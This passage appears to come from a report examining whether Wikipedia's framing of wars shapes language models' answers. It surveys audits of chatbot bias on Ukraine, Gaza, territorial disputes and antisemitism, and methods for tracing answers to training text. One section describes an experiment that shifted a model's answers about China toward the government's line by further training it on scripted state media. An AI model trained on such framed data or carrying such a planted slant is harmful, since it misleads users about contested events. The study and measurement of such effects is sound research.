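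Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and many more summaries have appeared since. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models whose required summaries the lab couldn't find. It gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly a C or C+ for transparency, and the Swiss model Apertus an A. The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none listed the specific websites they crawled. Without the version, nobody can work out which text of a war article the model might have trained on.

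OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It doesn't mention Wikipedia, though it refers to "reference materials", which could include it. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gives categories such as research repositories and "general-interest sites". OpenAI also reports using earlier GPT models to generate training text, so Wikipedia's framing of a war could pass from one model to the next even if the newer model isn't trained on the article itself.

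The summary does allow a rough upper estimate. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and Liu and colleagues counted 4.7 billion in English Wikipedia. To give Wikipedia the 3 percent weight it had in GPT-3, OpenAI would have needed at least 300 billion tokens of it, or about 64 passes. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating even their best material more than about seven times, because further repeats add little. Seven passes would give English Wikipedia a weight of no more than 0.33 percent. Direct copies of the encyclopedia therefore almost certainly weigh much less in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-3, though the estimate doesn't cover translations or rewritten text.

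Stricter enforcement would help only a little, because the EU's form has no field for sampling weights. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three broad ranges, the names of large datasets and a summary of the sites crawled. Orr argues that a list of contents gives little insight into why developers included something. Such a list also gives little insight into how much of it they used. The developers of Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 could both truthfully write "Wikipedia" on the form, although LLM-jp-4's pretraining included about five times as many passes through it as Olmo 3's.

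## Auditing model answers about wars

Most developers don't disclose how much of Wikipedia they train on, but anyone can ask their models about a war. An audit does this systematically, using controlled questions. The argument that models inherit Wikipedia's framing depends on evidence that their answers lean towards one side of a war, and most of that evidence comes from audits.

### How an audit is built

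If a researcher asks a chatbot once, in English, whether Norland was justified in invading Sudmark, and it answers that Norland had legitimate concerns, that answer shows very little. The chatbot might agree just as readily that Sudmark was right to resist, or answer differently a minute later.

Paired statements help control for a model's tendency to agree. The researcher writes one statement for each side on the same issue, such as "Norland's security justified the war" and "Sudmark's security justified its resistance", and compares the model's agreement with the two. A list of one side's claims, such as the ten Russian narratives about Ukraine in *Friend or Foe?* (2026), can show whether a model accepts propaganda, but a model that agreed with everything would also do badly on it.

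Researchers translate prompts to compare a model's answers across languages, but the translation itself can change the answers. If it turns "invasion" into "operation", the model is answering a different question. Native speakers can check the translated prompts, or a program can translate them back into English for comparison with the originals. Researchers can also ask similar questions about a war in which neither Norland nor Sudmark fought. If the answers differ just as much between languages, the difference has little to do with those two countries.

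Models choose their words partly at random, so researchers ask each question many times and average the results. *Stochastic lies*, an earlier audit of three chatbots on Russian disinformation about Ukraine, found that answers to the same prompt varied between runs. Repetition reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct for a poor choice of questions, such as relying on a single loaded statement.

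A scoring rule turns the answers into numbers. It has to cover refusals, because a model that declines to criticise Norland but criticises Sudmark treats the two differently, even if every answer it gives is fair. Researchers also have to decide what to measure.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | How far the model agrees that the invasion was justified | The wording and emphasis of ordinary answers |
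| Factual estimate | How many people the model says a strike killed | Slant in an answer whose facts are all correct |
| Word choice | How often the model writes "invaded" or "responded" | Whether the model is quoting a phrase or adopting it |
| Open answer | How the model explains the start of the war | Slant that the people or programs scoring the text don't notice |

### Twenty statements in 112 languages

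Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested three recent models on the war in Ukraine: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model scored its agreement with twenty statements, ten times per statement in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 responses in total. The statements form ten pairs, on topics such as sanctions, Western weapons and Crimea. In the pair on responsibility, one statement puts substantial blame for the war on NATO's expansion and the other puts it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy.

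Chupilkin's main measure is the balance, the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. For one model and one language, with ten topics, the formula is:

balance = (1/10) × the sum over topics of (pro-Russian score − pro-Ukrainian score)

Each score in the formula is already an average of ten responses. The balance runs from −100, for complete agreement with Ukraine's side and none with Russia's, to +100 for the reverse. Here is the same calculation for an invented audit with two topics:

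| Language of the question | Topic | Agreement with Norland's statement | Agreement with Sudmark's statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudmark's | Responsibility | 10 | 85 | −75 |
| Sudmark's | Borders | 15 | 80 | −65 |
| Norland's | Responsibility | 35 | 75 | −40 |
| Norland's | Borders | 20 | 70 | −50 |

The balance is −70 in Sudmark's language and −45 in Norland's. The model's answers favor Sudmark in both languages, but less strongly in Norland's.

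The actual results were almost the same as in this example. Averaged over the three models, the balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin Chinese, and it leaned towards Ukraine in every language. These results don't support the expectation that the models repeat the Kremlin's account when asked in Russian.

A balance of zero would mean equal distance from the two sides, not neutrality in Wikipedia's sense. Chupilkin notes that the labels show the direction of an argument, not whether it is true. One statement, which most states and international lawyers would accept, bases Ukraine's claim to Crimea on its internationally recognised borders. A model that followed the weight of scholarship would therefore score below zero, though nobody has worked out how far. The audit can show that the Russian and Ukrainian answers differ by 25.5 points, but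 not which is closer to the right figure.

Chupilkin next gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these averages with three outside measures. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean an exact linear relationship, and 0 no linear relationship.

| Outside measure | Countries | Correlation with the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.57 |
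| Lack of support for Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.38 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.71 |

Countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have publics that liked Russia less, to vote with Ukraine more often at the UN and to give Ukraine more aid. Measured by squared correlation, the answers share about half of their variation with aid, a third with public opinion and 15 percent with the UN votes.

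The pattern is fairly robust. Dropping any one pair of statements barely changed the order of the countries, and all three models showed every relationship. Countries that share a language aren't independent cases, since every country whose only language is Spanish gets the same balance. But when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages, the correlations became slightly stronger.

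Weak performance in small languages may explain some of the worldwide pattern. The balance closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with very little text online. A model that performs poorly in a language might rate both statements in a pair at about 50, which would move the balance towards zero and make the language look relatively pro-Russian. Bambara in Mali and Dhivehi in the Maldives may have the same problem, and both countries were also near the relatively pro-Russian end of the ranking. Weak performance can't explain the results in Russian or Mandarin, though, because models train on a great deal of text in both.

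The translations are another weak point. Software produced and checked them, and Chupilkin acknowledges that these checks don't establish that the statements mean the same thing in all 112 languages. A gap of two or three points between languages therefore means little. The Russian–Ukrainian gap is more than five times the standard deviation between countries, so mistranslation would have to be severe to explain all of it.

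Chupilkin suggests that information warfare might be responsible, if each side's messages spread across languages and end up in training data. Chupilkin cites evidence that extra training on Chinese state media can shift a model's answers, but writes that the study "does not trace particular narratives through training data". The study also didn't compare the answers with Wikipedia articles.

### The Anti-Defamation League's four models

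On 25 March 2025 the ADL published its own agreement test, *Generating Hate*, which JNS noted came a week after the ADL's report on Wikipedia's editors. Researchers put 86 statements to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama and collected 8,600 responses from each model, or 34,400 in all. The statements covered prejudice against Jews, bias against Israel, the war in Gaza, and conspiracy theories, some of which involved Jews. The models chose from four options ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The best answer scored 4 and the worst 1.

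Llama had the worst overall average, and GPT scored lowest on the statements about Israel and the war. All four models did worse on bias against Israel than on bias against Jews. The ADL used one well-designed pair of questions, which asked whether the US government was behind the September 11 attacks and whether "the Jews" were. The models rejected the claim about the government, but all except GPT did noticeably worse on the one about Jews. Since both claims are false, the difference is good evidence of a double standard.

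The statements about Israel are harder to interpret. A model that somewhat agrees with a criticism of Israel might be prejudiced, or it might agree just as much with the same criticism of any country at war. Comparing the scores with those on bias against Jews doesn't show which is true, because people can reasonably judge a government and an ethnic group differently. The ADL acknowledged that its scale could mistake factual errors for prejudice, and called the study exploratory.

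The prompt's wording, "What is the most likely answer to the following question", adds to the uncertainty because a model could interpret it as a request to predict other people's answers. When researchers introduced themselves with a Jewish, Arab or Anglo-American name, the average score fell from 3.57 to 3.4. Both figures are much closer to the best possible score than to the worst.

The ADL left refusals out of the averages, although 26 percent of Llama's responses and 1 percent of Gemini's were non-answers. Suppose a model answers 74 times out of 100 with an average score of 3.2 and refuses the other 26 times. Its average is 3.2 if refusals are ignored, 3.41 if each counts as a rejection of prejudice, worth 4 points, and 2.63 if each counts as the worst answer. The choice could change a ranking, and the ADL wasn't sure whether a refusal was a good sign or another form of bias.

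Meta replied that the ADL had tested an older model and that people usually ask open questions "that allow for nuanced responses", according to Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025). The objection to multiple choice is fair for questions about the causes of the Gaza war, but weak for the false claim that Jews carried out the September 11 attacks, which a model can reject without nuance. In another ADL test, published in January 2026, xAI's Grok did worst of six models, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026).

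The ADL named Wikipedia and Reddit as examples of user-written training text that can leave latent bias in a model, but said the cause of its results was outside the study's scope. In *Letter to Meta*, US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) cited the finding about Llama and worried instead that antisemitic posts on Meta's own platforms would make its models worse. The test results don't support either explanation over the other. Anyone who combines the ADL's two reports to conclude that biased editors produced biased models is making the kind of unsourced connection that Wikipedia's policy on original research forbids.

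### Death tolls and borders

Numbers are easier to compare across languages than opinions. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of violent events. They gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the attacker, date and place of each strike, and asked how many people had died. They asked 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked. ChatGPT did the translations, and native speakers checked a sample of them.

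The death tolls were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has fewer than Turkish, so the number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern. Each percentage is the difference between the two estimates divided by their average. If the model averaged 11.7 deaths for a strike in Arabic and 8.3 in Hebrew, the difference would be 3.4 ÷ 10, or 34 percent, although 8.3 is only 29 percent below 11.7.

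These averages exclude evasive answers, in which the model denied the strike or described another event. Such answers were much more common in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, the model often described how Kurdish militants had killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave. If Steinert and Kazenwadel had counted evasive answers as zero deaths, the average difference would have exceeded 50 percent.

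Steinert and Kazenwadel also asked GPT-3.5 what had happened in each strike and counted words in the answers. The Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, which used "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic. The framing differs because the Arabic answers emphasise the victims and the Hebrew ones the reason for attacking.

The study's most useful test of the inheritance argument is its check on Arabic news. Reports from the days after each strike gave death tolls close to those in the database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's Arabic figures were much higher than both, so the model was not repeating an inflated Arabic count. Steinert and Kazenwadel think it mixed up strikes, attaching the totals of famous attacks, or of whole campaigns, to small ones. They found a Turkish-language news report with a death toll for only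 one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which may be why the model so often gave no answer in Turkish.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller check on ten strikes per conflict, though it gave exact figures less often. Both models are now old, and a current chatbot may look up the strike instead of guessing, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of what users see in late 2026.

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) tested the same idea earlier on territorial disputes, in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. They asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, using the claimants' 49 languages. They translated the template "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?" once per language and then filled in the names, so the wording stayed the same from one dispute to the next.

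GPT-4 named the country that controlled a territory 76.9 percent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 percent of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. The bias score is the difference divided by the lower figure, (76.9 − 63.2) ÷ 63.2, or about 22 percent. Asked about Crimea, GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, adding a note about international recognition or the illegality of the annexation. A score that records only the country named omits these notes, although they matter to a reader.

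When Li and colleagues had the model answer as a UN peacekeeper, the bias score fell to about 10 percent and GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. But the role made its answers inconsistent on the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria. GPT-4 had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, and as a peacekeeper it switched to "Syria" in Arabic only. An instruction to be neutral can therefore reduce the average difference between languages while creating a new difference in a particular dispute.

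The answer key for this audit came from English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. GPT-4 matched the key 79.5 percent of the time in English, but that isn't evidence that it learned the answers from Wikipedia, since facts such as Spain's control of Ceuta also appear in any good atlas.

### Counting words and comparing answers

Audits of word choice come closer to measuring framing as Entman defined it. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) counts phrases in text that four models wrote about the war in Ukraine. Russia "claims" something 224 times. Ukraine "denies" something 20 times, and Russia does so once. Sentences like "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appear 30 times, and sentences in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges appear six times.

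These habits don't all favour the same side. "Claims" casts doubt on what Russia says, while sentences with "despite" present Russia's advance as the main point and Ukraine's resistance as an obstacle. Combining them into one score would hide both effects. Like the verb scores for Wikipedia's articles on battles, the counts partly reflect what happened in the war. A comparison with news reports from the same months would show how much of the imbalance the models add.

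Open answers contain everything a user would read, but they are the hardest to score. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, had a model analyse one document from Ukrainian civil society, using equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The two analyses differed substantially in rhetoric, ideological position and conclusions. The model analysed the same document both times, so the difference can't have come from looking up different facts. But one document is too few to show how often this happens.

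Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026), in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, used a more systematic method. They wrote neutral English statements about events in the war and paired each with a Russian-oriented and a Ukrainian-oriented text from news outlets or Telegram channels. They asked several models about the events, using several kinds of prompt, and measured how close in meaning each answer was to the two texts. An answer at a distance of 0.30 from the Russian text and 0.20 from the Ukrainian one would lean towards Ukraine by 0.10.

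An answer that describes a Russian claim at length in order to reject it could still be close to the Russian text. Shabat and colleagues therefore also examined five kinds of propaganda technique, including emotional manipulation, the treatment of sources and the choice of place names. Each model had its own leaning and mix of techniques, which stayed stable across prompts. Standard tests of factual accuracy didn't detect them, as one would expect if the models differed more in framing than in facts.

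### Swapping the countries

An audit can also keep the language fixed and swap the countries' roles. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as an attack on a town called Eastville. In one version Russia is the aggressor and Ukraine the target, and in the other they trade roles. Every other fact stays the same. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

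Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each answered 800 pairs of prompts, for 5,600 pairs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair. It scored differences in framing, severity, argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum of 15. It judged every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because order can affect a judge's scores.

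Two long answers will always differ a little, so Abboud and colleagues also ran the scenarios with controls: fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany. GPT-OSS-20B's inconsistency score was 4.53 for countries in conflict or political tension and 3.75 for the controls, so most of its inconsistency was unrelated to disputes between countries. Qwen3.5-122B had a much larger gap, with scores of 4.96 and 2.85. All seven models treated the disputed pairs less evenly than the controls, and for six of them inconsistency increased most in framing.

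The totals averaged 5.24 for Russia–Ukraine and 4.85 for Israel–Palestine, compared with 2.89 for Ethiopia–Eritrea. They measure how unevenly a model treated the two countries, not which one it favoured.

One-sided refusals account for part of the unevenness. In 22.3 percent of the disputed pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. Excluding the pairs in which it rejected a premise lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. Refusing both versions counts as even-handed by this measure, but it is little help to someone trying to understand a war.

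Two checks reduce the concern about using a model as the judge. Hiding the countries' names from Claude barely changed its scores, and a judge from another developer ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. Claude agreed reasonably well with two human annotators on randomly chosen pairs, but less well on pairs that the researchers had selected as difficult.

The deeper problem is that a model may have reason to find one version of a scenario more believable than the other, even though Abboud and colleagues set the scenarios in the future, where no facts contradict them. If Norland has invaded Sudmark twice, being more sceptical of a story in which Sudmark invades Norland isn't obviously prejudice. But that scepticism is a fault when the model is told what happened and only has to say how the law applies. The audit was also entirely in English, so it can't show whether Qwen would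 be more or less even-handed in Chinese.

### Why the answers don't identify Wikipedia

Changing the language of a question changes which Wikipedia edition is most relevant, but also which newspapers, government websites and forums are. The Ukrainian sources of each kind probably lean towards Ukraine more than the Russian ones do. If a model learned its lean entirely from newspapers, Chupilkin's balance could still be −70.5 in Ukrainian and −45.0 in Russian. The correlations with opinion polls and UN votes don't separate Wikipedia's influence from that of other sources, because public opinion in a country probably correlates with the views of its press, politicians and Wikipedia editors.

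All developers can download the same Wikipedia, so its content alone cannot explain differences between models. Both Qwen models, which a Chinese company developed, were considerably less even-handed in scenarios involving China than in other disputes. Models from other developers showed a much smaller shift in the same direction. Post-training or the choice of other training text seems a more likely cause than Wikipedia, although nobody has ruled out that developers weight Wikipedia differently.

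Answers can also contain a bias that no source contains. The inflated death tolls that GPT-3.5 gave in Arabic didn't match those in the Arabic press, and a model could confuse two airstrikes even after training on accurate articles about both. It is therefore unsafe to infer a slanted article from a slanted answer, even when the slant is in the expected direction.

When answers do resemble a source, Wikipedia is rarely the only possible one. *“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”* (2026) examined answers from four chatbots in November 2024 and found that they mostly framed the war in Ukraine as US and European news organisations did, with Russia as the aggressor. English Wikipedia's editors are supposed to take their framing from the same kind of outlet. A chatbot answer that closely matches the Wikipedia article would therefore probably match those outlets' coverage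 too.

Researchers could design an audit around cases where Wikipedia and most mainstream outlets use different words. For example, English Wikipedia's title for the Nuseirat raid has called it a massacre since January 2025, but most mainstream outlets do not. If models with web search turned off used the word much more often than those outlets did, and models trained on older text did not, Wikipedia would be a strong candidate for the source. Aid groups and Al Jazeera would also be possible sources, because they had used the word too. To separate these influences, researchers would have to examine the training text and test whether changing it changes the answers, as Chupilkin writes of his own results.

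## Tracing a frame back to the encyclopedia

A model's answer can resemble a Wikipedia article because both draw on the same newspapers, agency reports and scholarship, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that training on Wikipedia influenced the answer. Researchers can test for that influence in several ways, including searching the training text and changing it.

### Similar frames from shared sources

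*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) was an early attempt to connect Wikipedia's slant with a language model's, though it concerned party politics rather than wars. Rozado collected 1,628 terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and used GPT-3.5 to rate the sentiment with which English Wikipedia used them. Right-leaning American figures tended to appear in somewhat more negative passages than left-leaning ones. Rozado found no such pattern for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

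Rozado then compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so a name that often appears near "corrupt" ends up close to other negative words. Rozado trained one set of embeddings on Wikipedia alone, measured how close each political name was to positive and negative words, and repeated the measurement with embeddings from OpenAI. The two sets of results were mildly to moderately correlated.

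Rozado argued that Wikipedia was probably influencing the models, since the models could hardly have influenced an encyclopedia that existed before them. But Rozado also acknowledged that a hidden variable might influence both. News coverage is the obvious candidate, and a third set of embeddings, trained on newspapers, would have allowed a check. The partial correlation measures how closely Wikipedia (W) and the model (M) agree once their shared resemblance to the news (N) is taken out:

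partial correlation = (r_WM − r_WN × r_MN) ÷ √((1 − r_WN²)(1 − r_MN²))

Suppose Wikipedia and the model each have a correlation of 0.7 with the newspapers and 0.5 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for the newspapers, is then (0.5 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or 0.02, so Wikipedia adds almost nothing to what the newspapers explain. If their correlation with each other were also 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.41, and the newspapers could not explain all of the resemblance. Rozado's figures don't allow this calculation, and they measure tone, which is a poor guide to framing.

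Later researchers could examine training text directly, but they ran into the same problem. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models and compared the stances in that data on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' own. The average correlation was 0.88, but the correlation between the different pretraining collections was 0.96. A model's stances would therefore probably match a collection it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

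One of their collections, RefinedWeb, excludes all pages from wikipedia.org, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dated Data*. It still leaned the same way as the other collections on all eight issues, so a collection can evidently acquire this slant without Wikipedia's own pages. The evidence is imperfect because Cheng and colleagues also found copies of Wikipedia articles in RefinedWeb that came from other websites.

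For wars, state media are another possible source of a model's framing. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. Russian outlets supplied 8.26 million of the English pages, second only to American outlets. Russian and Ukrainian state media took opposing positions on Crimea, with Russian outlets emphasising who controls it and Ukrainian outlets emphasising its internationally recognised status.

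State media made up only 0.19 percent of FineWeb's English pages by 2025, but Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up even less of Olmo 3's pretraining text, at 0.04 percent. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts pages and the second counts tokens. Wikipedia's editors can deprecate Sputnik as a source, but that doesn't remove its articles from the web pages that developers collect. A model that calls Crimea Russian when asked in Russian could have learned to do so from sources other than Russian Wikipedia.

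### Matching text and completing sentences

If the training data is public, researchers can search it for the words in an answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. The tool searches the text from every stage of training and shows the documents that contain the same words in the same order. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 450 tokens.

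*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes SimpleTrace, a later version of the method. For each token in the answer, the program finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training data, and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. It then scores each run by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so rarer phrases get lower scores. For example, if each word of "at the end of" made up 1 percent of the training data, the score would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If each word of "Norland's defensive border incursion" made up one in 100,000, the score would be 10⁻²⁰. A match on the rare phrase is much more informative, and the program retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.

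If those ten documents are the Wikipedia article and nine copies of it, the encyclopedia is very likely the source. If they include a news agency report that the article cites, the match can't show whether the model learned the frame from the article or the report. Matching also helps little with a frame that depends on one verb, because "invaded" appears in millions of documents.

Models may also take a position without copying anyone's words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an open model, OLMo-2-32B, and found little verbatim overlap with the training data in any language. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision. A decision may be only a word or two long, which could explain its small share. But the low overall overlap suggests that a search for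 copied text would miss most of a model's framing.

When the training data is secret, researchers can use a completion test instead. They give the model the first half of a distinctive sentence and see whether it produces the second half. Exact copies are rare, so they usually accept near-copies. They often measure closeness by counting the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's ending into the real one, then dividing by the length of the longer ending. In the study of Chinese state media described below, an ending that scored under 0.4 counted as memorised.

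That threshold is sensible for detecting training text but too loose for detecting a frame. Suppose the article has "invaded Sudmark" and the model writes "attacked Sudmark". Turning one into the other takes five single-character edits, and the longer phrase has 16 characters, so the score is 5 ÷ 16, or 0.31. The sentence would count as memorised even though the model had changed the word that editors disputed. A completion test on war articles would need to score the disputed words separately.

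Cheng and colleagues used perplexity to work out which version of Wikipedia a model had learned best. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average error per token, so lower is better. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 20 percent has a perplexity of 5 on that token. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited English articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.

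Models trained on The Pile had the lowest perplexity on article versions from around March 2020, the date of The Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. Shared sources can't explain this result, because newspapers don't change their wording each time somebody edits Wikipedia. A model that predicts the March 2020 wording best must have learned from Wikipedia's own text or copies of it. This doesn't show that the model uses an article's frame to answer questions.

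The same method found that RedPajama best fitted Wikipedia's text from 2019, although the model's training data included a snapshot from March 2023. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in that data were older versions, mostly from general copies of the web. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has since applied the method to five more models. But the method needs many articles. Cheng and colleagues found the results less consistent with only 50, so a researcher couldn't use it to date what a model had learned from the "Gaza genocide" article alone.

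### Adding Chinese state media to a model

Changing the training text is the most direct way to find out how it affects a model. *Dolma* (2024) describes the standard method, a data ablation, in which developers train models that differ only in one choice of data and compare the results. Training large models from scratch many times is too expensive for most researchers, so they often train an existing model on extra text instead.

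The strongest evidence that framed text changes a model's answers comes from an experiment of this kind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected, using about 530,000 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and another 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

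The first search for state-coordinated material covered the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection with about 189 million Chinese documents. About 3.1 million of them, or 1.64 percent, shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article to count as matches. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news websites, so most of this wording had spread to other sites before developers collected it.

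Waight and colleagues report that documents sharing text with state media were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts state media's text wherever it appears, but Wikipedia's only on its own site. When they matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13 percent of the documents, which gives a fairer ratio of about 12 to 1. Even at that ratio, Chinese Wikipedia is an unlikely explanation for a model answering in Chinese with the government's framing.

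Completion tests suggested that commercial models had also trained on state-coordinated media. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that media, GPT and Claude models reproduced the rest between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the time. These rates were at least as high as the rates for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web.

In their experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained separate copies of Llama-2-13b, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled media that matched the scripted articles in topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same basic post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the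 original model's answer.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original model almost 80 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and so did the copy trained on 64,000 web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

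This experiment is useful because it compares the scripted articles with unscripted news that covered similar subjects in the same years. The difference in their effects therefore can't come simply from training on more text about China. It must come largely from how the scripted articles presented those subjects, including what they left out. This is good evidence that training on framed text moves a model's answers towards the frame.

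The size of the effect is harder to generalize to Wikipedia. The 80 percent figure is the share of answers that became more favourable, and doesn't show by how much. The scripted articles were also added at the end of pretraining, when new text probably has the most influence, and were in a language the model barely knew. The effect shrank when Waight and colleagues used Chinese examples in post-training, though it replicated in a second model, Llama 3.1. But they first measured the change after 6,400 articles, so fewer might have been enough.

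The audits of commercial models fit the same explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing each question's language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, the less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government in that language relative to English. These audits are correlational, like those on Ukraine, and Waight and colleagues rely on the experiment to explain them.

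They expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a great deal of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text online. Wikipedia's coverage of wars mostly doesn't meet the first condition, since few wars have anything like 6,400 articles. These articles come closer to meeting the second, because editors who settle on a title such as "Gaza genocide" can use it in links throughout the encyclopedia. English Wikipedia clearly doesn't meet the third, though some of the small editions do.

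### 125 edits about animal welfare

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines the influence of 125 edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 English Wikipedia articles. These volunteers, who include Gnauck, add sourced passages on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The study uses two methods of data attribution, which estimates how much each training document influenced a model's output.

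The first method, TrackStar, compares gradients. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly lower its error on a piece of text. If a document and a question call for similar changes, training on the document should help with the question. Real models have billions of parameters, but two are enough for an illustration:

| Text | Change to first parameter | Change to second parameter | Similarity to the question |
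|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a supermarket's hens | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| Passage on its egg policy | +3 | +1 | 0.99 |
| Passage on its store locations | −1 | +3 | 0.14 |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of changes. For the passage on eggs, it is (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) ÷ (√5 × √10), or 0.99.

Brazilek and colleagues paired 36 passages on animal welfare with 36 other passages from the same articles. They then used Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 by similarity to each of 80 questions about animal welfare. The animal welfare passages made up 68 percent of the top five results, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52 percent, which is no better than chance.

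A high score doesn't show that Llama had trained on the volunteers' edits, because TrackStar can calculate a gradient for any text, including a passage written this morning. A passage on a supermarket's egg policy is also naturally more relevant to a question about its hens than a passage on its store locations, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

The other method, MAGIC, estimates what would have happened if a document had been missing from training. It records each step of a training run and works backwards to calculate how much each document changed the final error on a question. Brazilek and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated the run with five different document orders. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits every time.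 For the general questions, four to six of the ten came from the edits.

They also trained one copy of the small model on each set of passages and measured perplexity:

| Model | Animal welfare passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The model trained on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, 32 percent below the 12.4 of the model trained on random passages. But each model got better at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, as almost any model would. According to the abstract, the test passages were held out from training, but according to the method section, the models were tested on the same two sets they were trained on. If the method section is right, some of the improvement may be memorisation.

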